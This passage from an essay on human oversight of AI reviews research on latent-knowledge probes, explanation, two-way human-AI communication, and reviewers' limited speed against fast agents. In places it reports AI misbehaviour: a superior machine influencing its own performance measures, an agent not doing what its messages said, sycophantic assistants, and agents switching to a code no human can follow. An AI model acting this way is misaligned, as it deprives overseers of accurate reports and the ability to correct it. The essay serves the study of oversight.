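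They deliberately set a high standard, rejecting any proposal with a single conceivable failure. An engineer may settle for a method that usually works. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested some methods of this kind by training models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Probes could often recover the right answer from a model's internal activity while the model gave the wrong one. The best method closed 89 per cent of the gap between questions with Bob and questions without, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

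This is encouraging because it shows that honest reading can extend somewhat beyond the training cases. But unlike the owners of the vault, the researchers could tell which probes were honest, because they had planted the mistakes themselves and knew all the right answers.

### Whether superhuman reasoning must be incomprehensible

Some people think that these methods must eventually fail, whatever their details. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that for some decisions made by advanced AI, nobody can give an explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

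Yampolskiy's main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and their weights would be useless to the applicant. Naming only the two most important would leave out 98 others that contributed, so he considers such an explanation inaccurate.

To make the argument general, he compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing anything. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits, but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the whole model. He also compares explanations to mathematical proofs. A proof may be too long for anyone to survey, and Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof.

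The counting argument is correct, but it applies to all possible strings, most of which are random. A system that makes good decisions has found regularities in the world, and regularities make compression possible. Some good decisions may still depend on a vast number of small effects with no pattern a person could grasp, but the counting argument doesn't show that many do. The comparison with Gödel is even weaker. If a truth has no proof, the machine doesn't have one either, so its decision must rest on something else, which it might be able to report. Yampolskiy himself says the mapping from decisions to mathematical statements need not preserve their meaning.

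Much of the rest of his argument depends on his demand for complete accuracy, because he treats leaving something out as getting something wrong. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that the network would have approved her loan if her income had been £3,000 higher and everything else the same. This statement mentions only one fact out of a hundred, but it can still be completely accurate, and the bank can check it by running the network again with the higher income. The applicant learns what she could change, and a regulator could use many such statements to look for discrimination.

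People rarely need a complete explanation from each other. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) cites the example of a doctor who leaves out biological details that a patient wouldn't understand or that would worry her needlessly. Patients can rely on incomplete explanations partly because other doctors could follow the complete one and object to it, but there may be nobody who could do the same for a machine that outpaces every expert.

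Rost distinguishes opacity, where people can't see a system's reasoning because they lack the tools, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still couldn't follow it. Better research tools may remove opacity, but Rost thinks they can't remove incomprehensibility, which he expects in any system whose advantage comes from mental operations humans can't perform. He argues that public institutions work because overseers and those they oversee are roughly comparable in their thinking, a condition he calls cognitive comparability.

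One answer is to judge a machine by its results. Legislators can hold a central bank to account by comparing inflation with its target, even if few of them could do the bank's economic analysis. Rost takes this approach seriously but gives two reasons why it may fail with a far superior machine. The machine's actions may have such wide effects that nobody can tell what would have happened without them. The machine may also understand the measures of its performance better than its overseers do, and so be able to influence those measures.

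These are good reasons not to rely on results alone, but they don't establish how soon the problem arises. Rost defines a "radical" difference in capability as one at which overseers can no longer evaluate the machine well enough independently, so it follows from the definition that they can't oversee it. Only testing can show whether a particular machine has reached that point, and for which tasks. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, yet four grandmasters could apparently learn something from it.

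For many tasks, checking a result is much easier than producing it. Michie and Johnston point out that finding a square root takes some work, while squaring a number is easy. A person can therefore check a machine's square root by multiplying it by itself, without knowing how the machine found it. Similarly, a person can check a timetable for clashes or use a separate program to verify a proof line by line. Advice on a country's economic policy is harder to check, because the check may take ten years and remain disputed.

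Where no such check exists, people depend more on summaries and teaching, which can be useful without conveying everything the machine knows. A supervisor can use a summary to find the few decisions that deserve her attention, provided it reflects what the system has represented and not what she would like to believe. Teaching can give her concepts she lacked, but someone has to test whether she can use them. The vault's owners need a truthful answer about the diamond to stop the system in time, but they don't need to follow its reasoning about cameras and thieves.

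## What experiments on two-way communication have found

A person who reads a machine's account of its work may learn something, but the machine learns nothing unless she replies. In two-way communication, one party acts or speaks, the other shows what it understood, and the first corrects any misunderstanding. If this works, the machine gets a better estimate of what the person wants, and she gets a better idea of what it has understood.

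Many methods for inferring a person's goals include only half of this loop. In Fisac's simulated kitchen, for example, the human taught the robot by choosing informative actions, which she could do only because she knew what the robot believed. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) points out that real people may be unable to track a machine's beliefs this way, so it could help if the machine reported its current understanding to them.

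Researchers have tested full two-way exchanges both with people and with programs that simulate people. The simulation results need to be considered separately, because a simulated person never gets tired or distracted unless programmed to.

### Scouts that explained their proposals

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2022) tested two-way communication with 135 people in a browser game. Each player commanded three simulated robot scouts that had to find a safe path across an unknown map. The scouts could also save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect gold. The researchers gave each player percentages showing how much each of these four goals mattered, but the scouts couldn't see them.

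In each round, every scout proposed a route and the player accepted or rejected it. The scouts then revised their estimate of the percentages and moved. They made only one set of proposals per round, so players couldn't steer them by rejecting routes until the right one came up.

The scouts made two assumptions to infer the percentages from the player's answers. The first was that accepted routes were more likely than rejected ones to fit the player's priorities. The second was that a helpful player would choose the combination of answers that brought the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. Milli and Dragan had found that the second assumption can backfire when people aren't deliberately teaching. The scouts made it in every version of the game, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

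Yuan and colleagues measured both sides' understanding. They compared the scouts' estimate with the true percentages and asked players to set sliders to show what they thought the scouts believed. Few experiments measure such second-order beliefs directly.

The researchers randomly assigned 45 players to each of three groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a sentence about each route's main benefit, such as saving time. The third saw a full explanation, which included each route's drawbacks and how the scouts' priorities were changing.

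The researchers scored the scouts' estimates with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the goals in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. The scouts scored 0.2 with players who saw no explanations, 0.4 with those who saw brief ones and 0.5 with those who saw full ones. Ignoring ties, they put about 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The groups differed within the first quarter of the game. All the scouts learned in the same way, so the explanations must have helped by improving the players' answers.

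Explanations also helped players understand the scouts. Players who saw only the routes were no better at estimating the scouts' priorities at the end of the game than at the beginning. The other two groups improved, and players who received full explanations were the most accurate in the second half of the game.

However, the players with full explanations didn't teach the scouts significantly better than those with brief ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may not have been able to use all the extra detail while also studying the map. Another possible reason is that players had only eight possible combinations of answers to three proposals, so a rough idea of what the scouts believed may have been enough to choose the best one.

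This is good evidence that explanations can improve understanding in both directions, because the researchers assigned players at random and knew the right answers. But the study tested a narrow kind of "value alignment". The players' instructions set their priorities, so the scouts had to infer those assigned priorities rather than what the players themselves cared about. The researchers also did not test whether better alignment improves performance on the task, which they left to future work.

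### Saying which part is unclear

A machine that tells people what it doesn't know may be more useful to someone trying to teach it than one that explains what it wants to do. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter to her or she was concentrating on the coffee.

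The difficulty is clear from the model that the robot uses to interpret her demonstrations:

*P*(route) ∝ exp(Σ *βᵢθᵢφᵢ*)

Here *φᵢ* measures a feature of the route, such as its distance from the laptop, *θᵢ* is how much she cares about that feature, and *βᵢ* is how consistently she attended to it. The robot can learn only the product of *βᵢ* and *θᵢ*. If the product for distance from the laptop is close to zero, either she doesn't care about the laptop or she wasn't paying attention to it, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which.

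The robot therefore has to ask. It looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take that distance into account. In simulations, the robot generally learned the demonstrator's preferences faster this way than by asking about features chosen at random.

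Merker and colleagues also tested the idea with 12 people and a real robot arm. Participants knew that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. In one condition, the robot just asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it had learned to carry the mug, so that participants could see its mistakes. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Every participant tried all three conditions, in varying orders.

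On average, only naming the feature helped, improving the robot's choice of routes by about 2 per cent of the range of possible scores. The other two conditions made its choices slightly worse, and watching the robot was no better than getting no guidance. People who saw the robot pass too close to the laptop had to work out which of the four requirements it had misunderstood.

The gain is small, and the comparison favoured the explanations in two ways. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do in ordinary use. The learning method also gave extra weight to the named feature, which was justified only when the robot had directed people's attention to it. The result therefore reflects both a correct explanation and a method designed to use it.

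Still, both experiments suggest that people learn little about what a machine has understood just by watching it. A single action can fit many beliefs, as Suchman observed about people, and a sentence can rule out most of them.

### A kitchen with little time to talk

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested communication in a real-time task. Each participant controlled a chef in a video game and made burgers with a second chef, controlled by an agent built on the language model GPT-4o mini. Orders expired if the pair took too long, and beef left in the pan caught fire. Both chefs could see the whole kitchen and everything the other did.

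The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, in which both partners, only the agent, only the person or neither could send messages. Participants chose from prepared messages, such as a request for bread, while the agent wrote its own messages of fewer than ten words. Each participant played three games with each of two agents, one with a theory-of-mind module and one without. The module periodically wrote the agent a short description of the player's habits and likely plans.

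The researchers analysed 68 participants, 16 to 18 in each group, after excluding incomplete or unusable data. The table shows the average of each player's best score with each agent, and how strongly players agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the agent understood them.

| Who could send messages | Best score without module | Best score with module | Felt understood without module | Felt understood with module |
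|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 | 3.44 | 3.83 |

Pairs in which both partners could send messages scored lowest, and pairs with no messages scored highest. Communication had a statistically significant effect on the score. Pairs with two-way messaging also had more failures, such as missed orders and fires, than pairs in which only the person could send messages.

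Zhang and colleagues think the messages distracted people. In written answers afterwards, players said that sending messages added to their workload and made them play worse, and most of those who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them. The rating questions didn't cover workload, so the evidence for this explanation comes from the written answers.

Almost all players who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, so typing can't have taken much of their time. Perhaps reading the agent's messages while deciding whether to reply was distracting enough to lower their scores. Scores also varied more within groups than between them, so this experiment alone doesn't establish how much two-way messaging lowers scores.

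The theory-of-mind module made no significant difference to the score when the agent played with people. In a preliminary test with a simple program as the partner, the agent had averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Ten games with each version are too few to put much weight on that difference, but the result shows why a test with a program can't replace one with people. The program behaved consistently, while people changed how they played as they learned the game and got used to the agent.

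### Feeling understood

Overall, players felt better understood by the agent with the module, a statistically significant effect although the score hardly changed. The paper reports this for every group, but its averages show the opposite in the group where only the person could send messages. There, the agent without the module averaged 4.00 out of 5, the highest in the study. Most players noticed a difference between the two agents, but the researchers concluded that players couldn't accurately tell which one understood people better.

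Players said they judged the agent's understanding mainly by how well it coordinated with them. In a kitchen, this is reasonable but imperfect evidence, because an agent that always prepares the most urgent order would often put the bread out at the right moment without any model of the player. Speed can also affect how well understood people feel. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, slowing the AI system down made people feel less understood, although it knew no less about them.

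Feeling understood affects whether people want to keep working with a machine, but it doesn't show whether the machine has understood them. To find out, they need to compare the machine's conclusions with something they know independently, as Yuan and colleagues did when they compared the scouts' estimates with the true percentages. The researchers also measured trust and found no significant difference between the three groups, even though some had much better mutual understanding than others. The scouts always reached their destination, so players may have seen little reason to distrust them.

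### When talk is worth the attention

The experiments with people suggest that a message helps if it tells the other person something she can't see, if knowing it would change what she does, and if she has time to read it. The scouts' explanations met all three conditions. A route on the map didn't show how important the scouts thought gold was, players could correct a mistaken priority with their next answer, and they could take their time reading.

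In the kitchen, both chefs could see most of what they needed, and the orders kept coming. Some messages were still useful because they told players about the agent's plan, which was harder to see than its position. Players mentioned that when the agent said it was already doing a task, they could avoid doing it. But some noticed that the agent didn't always do what it said, so its messages may also have been unreliable.

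This explanation fits what Clark and Brennan say about people trying to keep their joint effort low, but it is still a hypothesis. The experiments differed in much more than time pressure, including how much each side could see and how well the machines communicated. A better test would use the same kitchen and agent throughout and pause the game for messages in half of the trials. If two-way messaging improved the score when the game was paused, the problem would be the timing of the messages, not their number.

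Designers can act on the basic point before that test is run. One question about the recordings, just before the agent cleans up the folder, would take less of the programmer's attention than a running commentary, and her answer could still change the result.

### How often language models ask

Language models have often failed to ask clarifying questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations between people with logs of people using AI assistants. The assistants were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, and 16 times less likely to make follow-up requests. Early failures to establish common ground also predicted later breakdowns.

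The comparison isn't exact, because the conversations between people came from a separate collection and concerned different tasks. People need less clarification when they ask for a recipe than when they book a trip. The assistants in the logs are also several generations old, so the ratios don't measure current models.

Training may explain part of the difference. An earlier paper, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2024), found that training on human preference data reduced how often models tried to establish common ground. People who rate single answers tend to see a question as a delay, and they may never find out that an immediate answer was based on a wrong guess.

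Models can also have trouble recovering from a wrong guess. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users to give models the same instructions either all at once or over several turns. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions came gradually. Models often made early assumptions, attempted a complete answer, and then relied too heavily on it when they learned more. The users were simulated, but real people often explain what they want bit by bit, so the problem is likely to affect them too.

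If an assistant asks about everything, the programmer will probably start approving its questions without reading them. How often a model asks therefore matters less than whether it asks when a wrong guess is likely and would cause serious problems. The robot in the study by Merker and colleagues comes closer to doing this by looking for the specific features that its teacher left unclear.

### Simulated partners

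Some of the largest reported gains from two-way adaptation come from studies without human participants. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) proposes bidirectional cognitive alignment, a training method in which a person and an AI system adapt to each other. The idea is much the same as in the bidirectional alignment framework of Shen and colleagues, but in the paper's main experiment a neural network stands in for the person.

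A simulated person had to guide an AI to a goal on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles. The AI saw only the squares around it, while the simulated person saw the whole map and sent short messages, such as a direction or a number. With the new method, the pair reached the goal in 85.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI adapted.

The method also limits how much each partner changes. Training adds a penalty for the simulated person if

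*D*(new behaviour, original behaviour) > *τ*

where *D* measures how different the two ways of behaving are and *τ* is the permitted change. Researchers can enforce this in a neural network because they control its training. They can't set such a limit inside a real person, who may adapt too little to benefit, or adapt so much that she stops noticing the machine's mistakes. Li and Song acknowledge that it's an open question how far AI should be allowed to influence human thinking.

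There are also reasons to doubt the gain in the simulation. The version in which only the AI adapted lacked an additional "instructor" network that could guide the pair, so some of the improvement may have come from the instructor rather than from mutual adaptation. The paper also reports 15 variants of the new method, each with a changed setting or component. All of them succeeded in only 3 to 16 per cent of attempts, supposedly in the same environment. The paper doesn't explain why these results are so far below 85.5 per cent. Until somebody does, the study is weak evidence for two-way adaptation even between programs, and no direct evidence about people.

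In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied what leads users to treat an assistant as if it had a mind, for example by confiding in it or asking what it thinks. Language models played both sides of 23,400 conversations. The researchers gave some simulated users one of 13 characteristics, such as extraversion or little knowledge of AI, and told the assistants to be neutral, to encourage the user's independence or to be sycophantic. They also gave half of the assistants five facts about the user.

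Nine of the 13 characteristics made simulated users send more messages that treated the assistant as having a mind. Attachment anxiety, a fear of losing closeness with others, had the largest effect, raising the share of these messages by 13.4 percentage points. The assistant's style made almost no difference to this share, but sycophantic assistants talked more as if they had minds and made more claims about what users were thinking or feeling.

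The simulated users didn't know that the assistant had been given facts about them, and when it mentioned one, some of them asked how it knew. Users played by two of the four models asked this in 9.4 and 7.7 per cent of their messages, compared with at most 1.4 per cent when the assistant had no such facts. The question is a repair, because the user has discovered that her model of what the assistant knows about her is wrong. An assistant could avoid the surprise by saying where it got a fact when it first uses it.

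All these results depend heavily on which model played the user. The share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind ranged from 17.8 per cent with one model to 52.9 per cent with another. Attachment anxiety raised that share by 24 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user, but by only 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. The 13.4-point average therefore doesn't describe a typical user, and may reflect how models act out a written personality more than how anxious people behave.

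The study also didn't test whether either side's model of the other was accurate. Users may be right or wrong about how an assistant works and what it will do, whether they ask it what it thinks or treat it purely as a tool.

Yan and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test with people, and cite a parallel study in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to real participants than to simulated ones. Simulated users hardly responded to sycophantic assistants, but Yan and colleagues warn against concluding from this that such assistants are safe. A simulated user has no need for reassurance beyond what its prompt describes, so its indifference to flattery is weak evidence of how a lonely person would respond.

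## Why people cannot keep pace with fast machines

In the kitchen experiment, one agent's messages, each under ten words, seem to have been enough to distract the people cooking with it. Someone who supervises AI agents at work may have to follow ten of them, each writing hundreds of lines of code an hour. She may react too late to prevent harm, or she may have more to read than she can get through.

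A fast machine can act before its supervisor has time to stop it, or produce more than she has time to read, and either problem can occur without the other. A trading program that makes one disastrous trade in a millisecond gives her hardly anything to read, but no time to stop it. Agents that write code for next month's release leave her time to stop any particular change, if she gets round to reading it. Both problems come from the time-scale gap, the difference between how fast a machine acts and how fast people can notice, understand and respond. Wiener blamed this gap for much of the danger of automation.

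### Reacting before the harm is permanent

A person can prevent harm by stepping in only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < *t*(irreversible)

When a machine develops a fault, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act before the harm becomes irreversible.

People respond quickly to signals they are prepared for. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) reports that people watching a sequence of stimuli took 32 milliseconds longer to react for each additional bit of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. At that rate, people take only 64 milliseconds longer to react to a signal with eight equally likely values than to one with two. But a supervisor's signals don't usually come from a short list that she has practised. When a machine does something unexpected,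 she can spend most of her response time understanding what happened.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The staffs of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

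High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. They were trading nearly a thousand contracts in the half-second that a person might take to press a key.

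The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5 per cent between 2:41 and 2:45:27. A second later, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The five-second pause gave traders' programs time to place new orders, but hardly gave a person time to find out why the price was falling. It worked without anyone having to understand the problem. Nobody can know how far the price would have fallen without it, but the timing is good evidence that the pause helped.

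The pause did not cover individual shares, and the trouble continued there. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after large price movements so that staff could assess the situation. Some firms then traded by hand, but according to the regulators they could follow only some of the shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others withdrew altogether. With few buyers and sellers left, some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. It was reasonable for each firm to stop and think, but the market kept running in the meantime. A pause gives people time without making matters worse only if it also stops whatever they are trying to understand.

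After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The harm from those trades was reversible because the exchanges had the power to cancel them, so the right-hand side of the condition depends partly on rules and institutions.

The regulators' account of the causes is disputed. The exchange objected to its emphasis on one seller, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing deceptive orders in the E-Mini market. The dispute doesn't affect the sequence of events around the pause.

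On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had a software failure that no automatic safeguard stopped. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had installed new software a few days earlier on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, but had missed the eighth. On that server, a new type of order activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted how much had been filled, so it kept sending orders.

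When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and didn't stop. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

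Knight's staff tried to fix the fault while the orders went out, but they misunderstood its cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function there too. They could act quickly enough, but their misunderstanding made the losses worse. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes.

Speed is only part of the explanation. From 8:01 that morning, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. That gave staff time to find the missing update, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to any automatic control. At the average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.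 A control that stopped trading at that point would have spared staff from diagnosing the fault while Knight was losing money.

Both cases come from financial markets, where much of the trading was already automatic and a firm can lose a fortune in a few minutes. They show how severe the reaction limit can be, but they are a poor guide to how often the supervisor of an AI agent will encounter it, which depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that drafts code for somebody to merge later leaves its supervisor plenty of time to react, while one that can delete files or send money may leave none.

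### A reviewer with ten agents

The second limit applies even when no decision is urgent. The share of a machine's output that a person can read is

share read = reading capacity ÷ output

up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

In an invented example, ten agents each write 500 lines of code an hour, and one reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Together they write 5,000 lines an hour, so she reads 8 per cent of their code. After eight hours the agents have written 40,000 lines and she has read 3,200. The remaining 36,800 lines would take her 92 hours to read even if the agents wrote nothing more. If she reads the code in the order it was written, she ends the day on code from the first 40 minutes.

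No agent in this example is especially fast. With just one of them to follow, she could read 80 per cent of its code.

A backlog also makes it harder to react in time. If she keeps reading in order, she will reach the day's last line after another 92 hours, or eleven and a half working days. She won't detect a fault in that line until then, even if she would recognise it at a glance.

She could read a random sample instead, which would give her an 8 per cent chance of reading any particular faulty line. If the same fault appeared in 30 places, scattered independently, she would have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults, but it would probably miss a disastrous fault that appears only once.

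The arithmetic unrealistically treats every line as equally hard to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that the length of an AI system's output is a poor guide to how long it takes to evaluate. A short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. An expert may also need only minutes to check a claim that would take a novice days. The 92 hours could therefore be far too high or far too low for a real project.

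Celik and Al-Hashimi also argue that a delay in checking isn't necessarily harmful. They use "verification debt" for the checks people haven't yet done on work they have already relied on. An unchecked idea adds to this debt only when someone uses it in a later claim or decision. By this definition, the reviewer's 36,800 unread lines are harmless while they stay in a draft. They become a debt when somebody runs them or the agents build more code on them, and each addition then makes an error harder to trace.

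Their example comes from mathematics. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts a month after it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, while mathematicians were still trying to understand the earlier proof. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 238 words a minute as the average speed for reading non-fiction. At that speed, one person would need about 490 hours, or 12 working weeks, to read 700 manuscripts of 10,000 words each, a length assumed only for this calculation. Checking the proofs would take much longer. Software can verify a proof written in a formal language, but Celik and Al-Hashimi note that people still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

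Machines also send each other messages that people may need to read. In August 2026, the research organisation METR documented an incident in which AI agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. That was far more than one supervisor could have read as they arrived, though people could still read them afterwards. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents speaking English found out that they were both AI systems and switched to a modem-like sound code that no human listener could follow. Switching to such a code is an obvious way for machines to save time, but it would leave people unable to follow any of the exchange.

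### What human information rates measure

Some researchers have tried to measure human speed in bits per second, which makes it possible to compare very different activities. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed such measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. Their simplest example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. If a word has five characters, the typist's rate is

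2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The fingers might cause this low rate, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In one competition, people inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor has to take in 65 bits during the inspection. A record-holder inspected the cube in about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits a second.

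Other estimates range from somewhat lower to several times higher. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that people can select and prioritise what to process at only three to four bits a second.

| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting and prioritising information in a laboratory task | 3–4 | Wu and colleagues |
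| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing English | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | Zheng and Meister |
| Listening to English | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 | Zheng and Meister |

These figures are rough. For someone who reads 238 words a minute, the typist's formula gives about 20 bits a second, which is below the range in the table. Xie and Alanwar, who collected many of the same estimates, consider them accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Even so, all of them are tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate the senses take in.

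Researchers disagree about what the low figure measures. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said the rate would be vastly higher if Zheng and Meister had counted these signals. But he found their argument convincing for conscious tasks, which include reviewing code.

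*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) interprets the figure narrowly, as the rate at which a person can settle the outcome of a given task. The estimates also come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed interface. They therefore don't establish a single speed for all brain activity or for every possible way of connecting a person to a machine.

A manager also can't use the figure to work out how many lines of code someone can review in an hour. A reviewer who either approves or rejects a change conveys at most one bit, whether she glanced at it or studied it all day. Oversight depends on how much she understood before she decided, which none of these rates measures.

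The estimates are more useful as a warning about displays. If the senses already deliver vastly more than a person can act on, another screen of activity will help a supervisor keep up only if it helps her choose what to look at. She may also overestimate how much she is taking in. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but Zheng and Meister explain that they feel they see the whole scene in detail because they find detail wherever they look. A supervisor facing ten agents' logs could easily feel that she is taking in all of them.

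### What happens to review when output grows

Software development is a good place to look for the volume limit because developers leave detailed records. They usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed pull requests in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code at the end as at the beginning.

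The researchers sorted the pull requests into three groups. The first came from "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The other two came from everyone else, one with detectable signs of AI use and one without.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person: no sign of AI | 77–78% | 79% |
| Reviewed by another person: signs of AI | no cases detected | 71% |
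| Reviewed by another person: fleet operators | 44–55% | 20% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines: no sign of AI | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines: signs of AI | no cases detected | 1.4 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines: fleet operators | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

Outside the fleet accounts, people still reviewed most pull requests, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. One would expect this if reviewers kept opening each change but had less time to read it.

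Comments fell less per pull request than per line. The monthly figures imply that reviewed pull requests with no sign of AI grew from an average of about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while the comments on each fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Most of the decline per line therefore came from larger changes, and a smaller part from fewer comments on each one. Neither measure shows how carefully reviewers read. A reviewer may study a good change for an hour and have nothing to say, and large changes may include generated files that nobody needs to examine.

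Some of the differences between groups are also uncertain. Changes with signs of AI had a lower review rate than other changes, but this gap disappears when the researchers weight repositories by number of contributors instead of pull requests. The fall in the review rate among fleet operators is much smaller in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, where the rate was 44 per cent in June 2026. The researchers defined fleet operators by how much they submitted, without checking whether they used AI.

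The "no sign of AI" group probably also contains a good deal of AI-written code, since some tools leave no trace. Bodkin and colleagues found traces in 17 per cent of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026 and treat that figure as a minimum. They say the falling comment rates suggest reduced attention, which seems about right.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from people with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was the reverse for changes that people wrote alone. Someone who knows the code less well is presumably more likely to miss an AI system's mistake, so reviewing their AI-assisted changes less carefully is risky.

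*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a medium-sized software company's internal records to study 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

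The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the share that received a human approval without comment stayed at about half.

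Judging by these figures, each person did about as much careful reviewing as before. A smaller share of pull requests received written comments, but the total had grown so much that the number with comments still rose by about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The company therefore kept up by letting more work bypass reviewers or be approved without comment, rather than by making careful review faster. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author.

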